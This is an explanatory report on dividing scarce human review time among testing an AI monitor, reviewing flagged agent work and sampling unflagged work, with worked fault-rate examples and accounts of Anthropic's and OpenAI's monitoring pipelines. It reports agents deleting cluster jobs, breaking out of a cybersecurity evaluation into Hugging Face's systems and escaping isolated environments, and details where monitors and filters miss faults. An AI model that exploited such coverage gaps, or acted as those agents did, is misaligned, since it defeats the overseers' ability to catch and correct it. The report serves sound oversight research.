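# Dividing scarce human audit time among an AI monitor, the work it flags and the work it passes

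## Three places to spend an hour of human review

AI agents are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. They write and run code, use other software and choose each step based on the last. In research and engineering, they produce far more work than people can read, so developers use another AI model, called a monitor, to screen it, and people review only a small part. Audit allocation is the problem of choosing which part people review.

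The problem falls under scalable oversight, the study of how a limited amount of human supervision can keep AI systems in check. The researchers who framed that field expected AI output that would be too difficult for people to judge. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI work exceeds experts' understanding. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes.

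### From agent to monitor to reviewer

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, a person who tried to follow all of the agents' work would face about 25 hours of activity for each eight-hour day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

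GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the review process that such companies have built. Monitors review transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine what was flagged, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. This monitoring is offline, meaning that the review happens after the agent has acted, so a reviewer who finds a problem may also have to undo its effects. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that spreads from research code into a trained model is expensive to fix, because the developer has to retrain the model, and that the flaw may go undetected.

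A work item is one reviewable piece of agent output, such as a code change, an experiment or a write-up. A fault is a serious problem in an item, whether an error or deliberate sabotage, for which a competent reviewer should reject it. An agent can produce a fault by misunderstanding its instructions or by faking the result of a failing test. A trusted monitor is one that its developers believe is not working against them, and it is often a weaker model than the agents it screens. Even if the developers are right to trust it, it can still miss many faults.

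The size of an item is a choice, and it changes every rate that follows. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whole "contributions", which are defined by purpose and effect and may include hundreds of code commits. Counting contributions instead of single code changes gives fewer items, and probably a higher share of them have something wrong.

People also intervene in agents' work while it is under way. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Researchers step in to get a task finished, not to audit the work, and Bodkin and colleagues note that an intervention rate does not distinguish people who understood the code from people who merely reacted to its output.

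### What the hour can buy

An overseer can use an hour of review to check the monitor itself. One way is to compare its past verdicts with a careful human reading of the same items. Another is to give it seeded cases, which are items with a known fault, and see whether it flags them. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that might be taken by a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert the organisation's research and checks whether its everyday oversight catches the attempt.

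Past failures can also serve as test cases. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer over old changes to its codebase and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This test used real bugs instead of constructed ones, but it could only include bugs that had eventually been discovered.

The same hour could go to reviewing flagged work. Most people picture this when they hear of human oversight, and it is necessary because flags are no protection unless someone follows them up. But it can also take up every available hour. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, compare this to computer security, where analysts face thousands of automated alerts a day, many of them false.

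The hour could also go to work that the monitor passed. Here the overseer draws items at random and reads them as if no monitor had seen them. Because every passed item has the same chance of selection, the share of faults in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in all passed work. A reader who picks out odd-looking items may find more faults but can't use them to estimate that share. Bodkin and colleagues propose both random and targeted selection for their own audits, which test whether the responsible staff understand a piece of work. Their auditors may choose work by importance, novelty or signs of thin human review, but some audits remain random so that the auditors can follow trends.

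### Catching, measuring, deterring

How much each use of an hour is worth depends on what the audit is for. One purpose is to catch faults in this week's work before anyone builds on them. Another is to measure how many faults escape detection, so that the developer knows how far to rely on the chain. A third is to deter deliberate faults by making discovery likely enough that sabotage is not worth attempting.

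Review of flagged work mainly serves the catching. The monitor has already sorted the items, and the flagged pile is where faults are densest.

Measuring how well the monitor works requires random samples of unflagged work, tests of the monitor, or both. With a random sample, the overseer can directly estimate how many faults the monitor is passing. With a test that uses seeded faults, the overseer can estimate what share of faults the monitor flags, and can score the test exactly because the right answers are known. But the test finds no faults in the real work, because the overseer planted the ones it contains. Its result also applies to real faults only to the extent that the seeded ones resemble them, a condition that GovAI attaches to its own recommendations.

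*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two aims. An AI system proposes decisions one after another, each with a confidence score that may come from a separate verifier, and a rule either accepts each decision or sends it to a human expert. The goal is to use the expert as little as possible while keeping the share of AI errors that go unaudited below a chosen limit. An overseer with a fixed staff has the reverse problem, because the number of reviews is set in advance and the share of unaudited errors varies.

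Deterrence depends on the chance of discovery. If the monitor flags a deliberate fault, the chance that people discover it rises with the share of flagged work they read. Within this chain, they can discover a fault the monitor passes only by randomly sampling unflagged work. Testing the monitor helps indirectly, if it leads to a better monitor. The evidence that audits change behaviour concerns people. Bodkin and colleagues expect their audits to make research staff more careful, and cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. Audits would deter an AI agent only if it took account of the chance of an audit and acted on it, which those experiments could not show.

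### An invented week

In an example with invented figures, agents produce 100,000 work items in one week, of which 100 are faulty. The monitor reads every item and flags 80 of the faulty ones and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. The audit budget, the amount of human review available that week, is 300 reviews of equal length.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
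| Unflagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Five rates describe this table.

| Rate | Definition | In the invented week |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all items that are faulty | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Monitor recall | Share of faulty items that the monitor flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound items that the monitor flags | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
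| Precision | Share of flagged items that are faulty | 80 / 1,079 = 7.4% |
| Residual fault rate | Share of unflagged items that are faulty | 20 / 98,921 = 0.02% |

A monitor this good is plausible. Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations with users for signs of harm. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, for one model, the system picks out 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is loose, because that system screens users' chats rather than research work, and its 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so the figure leaves out any harmful conversation that both miss.

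Recall and precision are easy to confuse, and here they are far apart. The monitor catches four faults in five, yet a reviewer who opens a flagged item will usually find nothing wrong, because the pile holds 12 or 13 sound items for each faulty one. The cause is the base rate. One per cent of 99,900 sound items is a much larger number than 80 per cent of 100 faulty ones. In symbols, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

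precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

When b is small, false alarms make up most of the denominator. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) relies on the same fact about deployed systems, that when misuse is rare, most of the traffic a monitor flags is benign.

This is why a detector's precision on a test set carries over badly to real traffic. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an AI auditor with a recall of 81.5% and a false-positive rate of 11.8% on a test set of 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs. Those rates imply that about nine in ten of its flags were correct. On the invented week, the same auditor would flag about 82 faulty items and 11,800 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A tuned version, with a recall of 72.8% and a false-positive rate of 5.9%, would flag about half as many items,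 but only about one flag in 80 would be correct.

The budget of 300 reviews covers 0.3% of the week's items, or 28% of the flagged pile. (Real budgets can be tighter. About 50 cases a week from Anthropic's offline monitoring reach human reviewers, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.) Suppose for now that a reviewer recognises every fault on sight. If all 300 reviews go to flagged items drawn at random, they catch about 22 faults on average. If they all go to unflagged items, they catch 0.06, or about one fault every four months. A review of a flagged item is therefore some 370 times as likely to find a fault as a review of an unflagged one. Reviewing only seeded cases catches no real faults. Any split of the 300 means getting less from one kind of review to get more from another.

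Random audits are much more likely to find a failure where failures are common. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that when a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With 20 faults among 98,921 unflagged items, 300 random reviews give a 6% chance.

### The faults that nobody sees

The numbers in the table above make it hard to justify spending any reviews outside the flagged pile, but real overseers do not have those numbers. The example assumes 20 faults in the unflagged row, whereas real overseers see only the faults in the flagged work they read.

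In a different week, there could be 1,000 faulty items instead of 100, and the monitor's recall could be 8% instead of 80%. The monitor would again flag 80 faulty items and, with a false-positive rate still about 1%, 999 sound ones.

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, faulty | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged, sound | 999 | 999 |
| Unflagged, faulty | 20 | 920 |
| Unflagged, sound | 98,901 | 98,001 |

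Reviewing flagged work catches the most faults but gives the least information about how many the monitor missed. In each week, reviewers could read all 1,079 flagged items, find 80 faults and report the same precision, even though the monitor missed 46 times as many faults in the second week.

Evidence that looks independent of the monitor can fail in the same way. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged on their own. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases, since a monitor with 8% recall might well catch those too.

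The two weeks differ in the unflagged pile. Reviewing 300 random items from it would have a 94% chance of finding at least one fault in the second week, compared with 6% in the first. But that would use the whole budget, and in either week the same 300 reviews could have caught about 22 faults in the flagged pile.

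## How much work reaches a human at AI developers today

In the invented week, the monitor reads every item and nothing stands between its flags and the reviewers. Real pipelines have more steps, and work drops out at each one. To take stock of a pipeline, an overseer needs to know how much of the work the monitor reads, how much of that it flags, how many flags survive any later filters, and how many cases a person finally reads. If agents produce N items, the monitor reads a share c of them and flags a share a of what it reads, and later filters keep a share k of the flags, then

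cases sent to people = N × c × a × k.

In the invented week, c is 1 and a is 1.08%, so 1,079 cases reach people if there is no later filter. A filter that discards 95% of flags would reduce that to 54.

Some faults are also lost before they reach a person. If each fault sits in a single item, a monitor with 80% recall that reads a quarter of the items flags a fifth of the faults. If it reads 0.2% of the items, it flags about one fault in 600. Filtering the flags can lose more. In the invented week, 7.4% of the flags are correct, so a filter that keeps only 5% of them has to discard real faults. The 54 cases it keeps can include at most 54 of the 80 faulty items, so even a filter that ranked every case perfectly would cut the share of faults that reach a person from 80% to 54%. A perfect filter that kept 300 cases, as many as the staff can read, would lose none of the 80.

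### Anthropic's pipeline in April 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives figures for most of these steps. Two offline monitors, both built on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, read the agents' work. One reads only the agent's output, including the reasoning it writes before acting, and the other also reads the prompt. How much they read depends on the source of the traffic, most of which comes through a few common scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps).

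| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions taken with tools, from the most common scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | A further 0.02% |

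The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags.

These rates apply to single steps, and an agent's run can have many. If each action has an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one action in a run of ten. Anthropic says this is why the second monitor covers most prompts from the common scaffolds. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance that at least one of the ten actions is selected is 2%, and a run would need almost 350 actions for that chance to reach 50%.

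The table excludes reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and most evaluations, because the pipeline does not cover them. Anthropic uses separate monitors during training and keeps logs so that staff can investigate later. Anthropic likens the gaps in its coverage of deployed agents to a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall. This comparison is reasonable as long as faults are no more common in the unread traffic than in the rest.

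The output-only monitor flags 1.2% of the traffic it reads, and the prompt-and-output monitor flags 1%. An earlier version of the second monitor, which did not reason in writing before giving its verdict, flagged 0.3%. Changes in the traffic may explain part of the increase. On 100,000 items, the reviewers in the invented week could read in full the 300 flags produced at a rate of 0.3%, but not the 1,000 produced at 1%.

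A second stage then removes common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of the prompt-and-output monitor's flags. A tool summarises the remaining transcripts, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. About 50 cases a week reach Anthropic's reviewers from the two monitors combined. Each case is a trajectory, the record of an agent's run, which researchers read by hand. They escalate anything that worries them, and staff then decide how much effort to put into investigating it.

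Anthropic does not give the total volume of traffic in this account, but its figures imply a minimum. If 30 summaries remain after a filter that keeps one flag in 20, there were at least 600 flags. At a flag rate of 1%, the monitor must have read at least 60,000 exchanges. The actual number is probably much higher, because the summarising tool picks out only the most concerning cases. A researcher therefore sees at most one summary for every 2,000 exchanges that this monitor reads.

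Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage of Anthropic's monitoring pipeline flagged the exchanges, but neither incident reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the pathways to the most serious harm. An overseer who measured only the first stage would count both incidents as successes. Anthropic also regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how each change affects recall, and its one simple test of that stage used five inserted transcripts.

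Anthropic staff also see agent work outside the 50 trajectories, because they usually check what the model produces for them. Anthropic counts this as a further form of monitoring, since staff know the model's common mistakes. It gives no figure for how much they check or how closely.

Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to see whether Claude models had scored other Claude models fairly during training and behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by text search or by other methods that did not rely on the models' scores. They did not find many important problems that the models had missed. Such reading can reveal problems in work that a monitor passes, but Anthropic describes it as part of assessing a new model, not as a weekly routine for agents at work.

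### More monitoring, the same number of human reviews

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. A security blog's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same sampling rates as in April. The prompt-and-output monitor had switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and about half of the text from agent scaffolds passed through it at some point. Sampling at the lowest rate, 0.02% of the remaining traffic, was inconsistent. Researchers still read about 50 trajectories a week.

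The commentary also describes an agent that no sampling rate could have caught. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An overseer calculating the share of work that is monitored has to include agents like these in the total, but a total taken from the logs leaves them out.

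Anthropic soon afterwards extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Its monitoring had largely missed evaluations, where it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. It built a real-time classifier for these. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

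The post gives no new figure for human reviews. Wider monitoring produces more flags, so if researchers still read about 50 trajectories a week, they now review a smaller share of the flagged ones.

At Anthropic, flags had already arrived faster than people could deal with them. Its automated systems also check training environments, the tasks models practise on during reinforcement learning, and a person had to rule on every environment they flagged. By spring 2026, problems in the environments were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

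Such a backlog grows quickly. If the reviewers in the invented week had to read every flag, they would finish 300 and leave 779. After four such weeks they would be more than ten weeks behind, and a fault at the back of the queue could spread into other work for all that time before anyone read the flag. A developer can stop taking in new work, as Anthropic did with its training environments, or add reviewers. Otherwise it has to leave some flags unread, either by filtering them out or by letting them wait.

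### OpenAI's pipeline from March to October 2026

OpenAI published a count of human reviews in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, the company had by then monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents over five months. No real conversations triggered an alert at the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, which the company's safety and security teams were sent to review. Many of these came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

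That is about 45 alerts a week, close to Anthropic's 50 trajectories. The two numbers count different things, but they suggest a similar scale of human effort. People see between one trajectory in 20,000 and one in 100,000, depending on what "tens of millions" means. At that rate, between one and five of the 100,000 items in the invented week would reach a person, compared with the 300 that its audit budget allows.

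In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations. Anthropic also had a gap in its monitoring of evaluations. After the July breach, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and described the new system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four layers, and each uses more computing power per case than the one before.

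The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. In the second layer, an AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent in the third layer reconstructs the case and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

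OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. This resembles the random sampling of unflagged work described earlier, except that an AI model reads the sample instead of a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the reinforcement learning runs of frontier models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer. The 5% sample therefore tests the probes only on the remaining traffic.

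A model reviewer can read far more than people can. In the invented week, a 5% sample of the unflagged pile is 4,946 items, about 16 times the human budget. On average, the sample would contain one of the 20 faults the monitor missed. In the second invented week, when the monitor missed 920 faults, the sample would contain 46. If the reviewer recognised faults reliably, it would be easy to tell the two weeks apart with few human hours. But if it overlooked the same faults as the monitor, both weeks would look clean. People have to read some of what the reviewer passes to find out which is the case. OpenAI's post lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating the system.

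Diario TI reports that, as of October, OpenAI monitored all internal Codex traffic and, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model uses tools. Such statements need checking, because METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, reviewed the earlier system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unread between May and July.

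The extra screening adds 20% to the computing power used during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company can buy computing power more quickly than it can train people to judge what the monitors find.

### How quickly a person looks

A weekly count of reviews doesn't show how long each case waited, which determines whether people can still stop the harm. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's most urgent alerts generally reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

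That speed applies to only part of the traffic. Alerts from frontier training can wake the person on call at any hour. For other traffic, OpenAI sends urgent alerts only during working hours, so one raised on a Friday night could wait until Monday. It has turned urgent alerts off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI limits alerts in these ways because false alarms are too frequent for staff to be on call for everything, so low precision also delays the response to correct flags. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

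A version of the same system monitors customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity with tools, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive the alerts themselves. The number of these cases that reach an OpenAI employee may be close to zero by design.

Anthropic's April account does not include how long trajectories wait for offline review. The rate of 50 trajectories a week does not show whether a researcher reads each one the same day or a week later.

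### The contractor chats

From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer at the time, and Anthropic had to review the traffic afterwards.

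Anthropic then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during those months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Most of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. That left 62 transcripts, about one for every two million exchanges, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

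A set of 62 transcripts is small enough to examine in full, and doing so is a good use of limited hours if the sorting was sound. The first sorting step depended on Sonnet 5's recall, and the second separated transcripts by who had written them and why. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's chats would have been among the about 378 transcripts that Anthropic set aside as red-teaming, so an auditor should also check a random sample of those.

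### What the companies publish and what they leave out

Anthropic publishes figures for most of the pipeline, from sampling rates to the weekly number of human reviews, as well as how often its monitors flagged the transcripts in its tests. OpenAI has been more specific than Anthropic about which traffic it covers and how fast people respond. But its October post gave no detection rates, according to Diario TI. Diario TI's own detailed account doesn't include the number of cases that people read.

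Neither Anthropic's April account nor the reports on OpenAI's system give the share of cases reaching people that turned out to be real problems. That share is the precision of the whole chain, and the companies could calculate it from their reviewers' verdicts with almost no extra work. Estimating the residual fault rate would take far more human reading.

Companies have some reason to withhold details. Anthropic removed descriptions of specific weaknesses from its public report to keep them out of search results and the training data of future models. That reason does not apply to the number of reviews or the share of flags that proved correct.

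Outside reviewers can see more, but the terms vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive other non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

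The terms at OpenAI were more restrictive. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The reviewers could not independently disclose anything it removed, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. METR's notice at first stated that OpenAI had fixed every vulnerability, but Diario TI reports that METR corrected it a week later because one fix was still under way.

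## Reviewing the work the monitor flags

The monitor in the invented week flags 1,079 items, but that number is partly the overseer's choice. A monitor can give every item a suspicion score, and the overseer picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms.

### Setting the threshold from capacity

According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, overseers in practice set the monitor's threshold by how much review is available, not by a target for precision. The overseer runs the monitor on ordinary work that is presumed sound, then sets the threshold so that the share of items scoring above it matches the share that reviewers can check. With 300 reviews for 100,000 items, that share is 0.3%.

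Strictly, this method limits the share of sound work that the monitor flags, whereas reviewers have to read every flag, including the correct ones. With base rate b, monitor recall r and false-positive rate f,

share of all work flagged = b × r + (1 − b) × f = f + b × (r − f).

The two shares therefore differ by no more than the base rate. In the invented week, they are 1% and 1.08%. If one item in ten were faulty, the same monitor would flag 8.9% of all work, and a budget based on the 1% would be far too small.

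Laboratory evaluations of AI oversight often fix human review at a small share of outputs, such as 2%. Whether that means 2% of sound work or 2% of all work hardly matters when 0.1% of outputs are faulty, but it matters more at 0.3%. A threshold that flags 300 sound items could also flag up to 100 faulty ones, and the reviewers don't have time to check all 400.

Some monitors can't meet a budget at any threshold, because they give too many sound items the highest score. One experimental monitor described in the benchmark gave about a quarter of harmless runs the highest score, so any threshold that flagged anything would flag at least that many. Another, tested on runs in which an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent read, never had a false-positive rate below 63%.

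An overseer with a fixed number of reviews can also do without a threshold, by ranking the week's items by score and reading from the top until the reviews are used up. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, point out that only the order of the scores matters, so they need not be accurate probabilities. Gulati and Wunder break ties at the cutoff at random. The drawback of ranking is that it isn't complete until the week ends, whereas a threshold can raise an alarm at once.

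### What each further review finds

If the reviewers draw 300 of the 1,079 flags at random, they find about 22 faults, as before. Suppose instead that they read the flags in order of score and the faults are spread as follows.

| Flags in order of score | Faults | Yield | Reviews per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 35 | 35% | 3 |
| Next 200 | 25 | 12.5% | 8 |
| Last 779 | 20 | 2.6% | 39 |

The top 300 flags hold 60 faults, nearly three times as many as a random 300. This count still assumes that reviewers recognise every fault, which tired reviewers do not. The average yield of these reviews is 20%, but an overseer deciding whether to move hours elsewhere needs the yield of the last reviews, which is 12.5%. Skipping the last 50 would miss about six faults, compared with 17 or 18 for skipping the top 50. Even the last 779 flags yield over 100 times as many faults per review as unflagged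 work.

How much ranking helps depends on how well the monitor sorts items at the very top, and the AUROC, the usual measure of ranking quality, may not show this. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given base rate, it depends only on the share of faults caught, averaged over every budget from reading nothing to reading everything, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%.

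Two monitors in the misuse benchmark had almost the same AUROC, 0.904 and 0.911, on attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. With false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless runs, one caught 78% of the harmful runs and the other 94%. Gulati and Wunder found a similar gap between two ways of ranking a language model's answers to school mathematics problems. The rankings' AUROCs did not clearly differ, but at a review budget of 5% one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Even 5% is more than 16 times the budget in the invented week. An overseer should compare monitors at the budget the reviewers have.

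### Ranking by harm as well as probability

Faults also differ in how much damage they do. Suppose one flagged item is an internal write-up with a 30% chance of a fault, and another is a change to access controls with a 10% chance of a fault that would do ten times the damage. Ranking by probability puts the write-up first, but ranking by probability times harm puts the access control change first, by 1.0 to 0.3. If that change also takes four times as long to review, its score per unit of time is 0.25, and the write-up ranks first again.

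Meta weighs similar factors when it decides which posts its human reviewers see first. It considers how much harm a post could do, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. For agents' work, the equivalent of sharing might be how much other work already builds on an item.

The choice of ranking can make a large difference to how much audits recover. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used US tax data from 2010 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing about 1.1 million returns a year for audit. When a model chose the returns most likely to understate tax by more than $200, the audits recovered $3.05 billion and 3.5% of them found nothing. When a model of the same type chose the returns with the largest expected understatement, the audits recovered $10.22 billion, although 23.3% found nothing. An overseer who judged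 audits by how often they found something would have picked the method that recovered less than a third as much.

The result reverses if the limit is on money instead of the number of audits, because audits of the highest earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. With $125 million to spend, ranking by expected amount recovered $2.2 billion, and ranking by probability recovered $3.7 billion. Ranking by expected amount divided by audit cost recovered $21.1 billion, but it placed almost all audits on people with lower incomes, whose returns are cheap to check. Similarly, an overseer who divides by review time may rarely read long and complicated work, which is a serious gap if agents respond to the review rule.

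Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add a further factor, how easily a reviewer can correct the error:

priority = probability of error × harm × ease of correction / cost of review.

Park and colleagues tested this on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, assuming reviewers could check a fifth of them. Ranking by probability and ranking by the formula (with equal review costs) caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But the formula selected about 102 that a reviewer could correct directly from the evidence, compared with 43 for ranking by probability. It also left more of the severe errors unread, because many of those were hard to correct. For a developer that can simply reject a faulty item, ease of correction probably deserves little weight. The test also depended on weights they had assigned to each type of error.

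Ranking flags by probability times harm requires more of the monitor's scores than ranking by probability alone. As Park and colleagues note, the product is an expected value only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose the monitor gives an experiment a score of 0.9 and a code change a score of 0.6, and a fault in the code change would do twice the damage. The products are 0.9 and 1.2, so the code change goes first. If the true probabilities are 35% and 3%, the products are 0.35 and 0.06, and the experiment should have gone first. Reviewers can use past reviews to correct the scores. If 35 of the top 100 flags turn out to be faulty, a flag in that range has about a 35% chance of being right, whatever its score.

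A flag can also shorten a review by showing the reviewer where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of cases in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Staff check everything the AI has flagged, starting with the riskiest cases, before turning to cases without flags. Reviewing all cases in order of risk, flagged or not, generally left more payment errors uncorrected for the same staff time. However, the simulated staff check only the flagged problem, so they miss any other error in the same case.

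### Gated auditing of agent traces

A similar choice arises when the auditor is a model. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, a study from October 2026, compares auditing every action an agent takes with auditing only the actions that a set of rules selects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the auditor in both cases, so auditing fewer actions saves computing rather than human hours.

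The rules check each action before the agent carries it out, and can match a single action or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending data out. When a rule matches, the auditor reads the agent's recent steps and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run. Sonnet 5.5 also wrote the rules and the auditor's instructions, and revised them over five rounds using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. A revision was kept only if it improved a score that rewarded recall and penalised false alarms and cost.

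The test replayed the 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs mentioned earlier.

| | Every action audited | Gate before tuning | Gate after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| False-positive rate | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Tokens (units of text) per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

Compared with full auditing, the tuned gate cut the text processed by 69% but caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. Full auditing caught ten runs that the gated audit missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the revealing action, such as a software upgrade that no rule covered or a click that the log recorded only by number. In the other five, the auditor had read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

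These recall figures are probably too high. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the auditor from processing a harmful transcript, and the study counted each block as a detection. Without those detections, recall could be as low as 55.6% with the tuned gate and 64.2% with full auditing. The false-positive rate is uncertain too, since the tuned gate wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe runs in a separate validation set.

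### What a second filter saves and loses

With so many false alarms, a developer may add a second filter, as Anthropic does. The Chinese technology company Tencent has a similar problem with software that scans its code for bugs. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), more than 90% of the scanner's warnings are false, and a person needs 10 to 20 minutes to check each one. The study tested language models as filters on 433 warnings, 105 of which pointed to real bugs. The best method combined a language model with conventional program analysis. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs, taking about a minute or less per warning.

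If a filter performed as well on the 1,079 flags in the invented week, the version that kept the most bugs would send reviewers about 60 sound items and 70 faulty ones. They could read all 130 and find ten more faults than they would by reading the top 300 flags in the original ranking, with 170 reviews to spare. The version that kept the fewest bugs would send them only 80 items, but it would discard 20 of the 80 faults the monitor had flagged.

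Real filters may do worse. In the Tencent study, which covered three common types of bug, a simple prompt to one of the same models removed only 26% of the false alarms. The warnings that every method got wrong came from functions that were, on average, almost 100 lines longer than usual. A filter with that weakness would discard real faults mainly in complicated work, where people might also find them hardest to spot.

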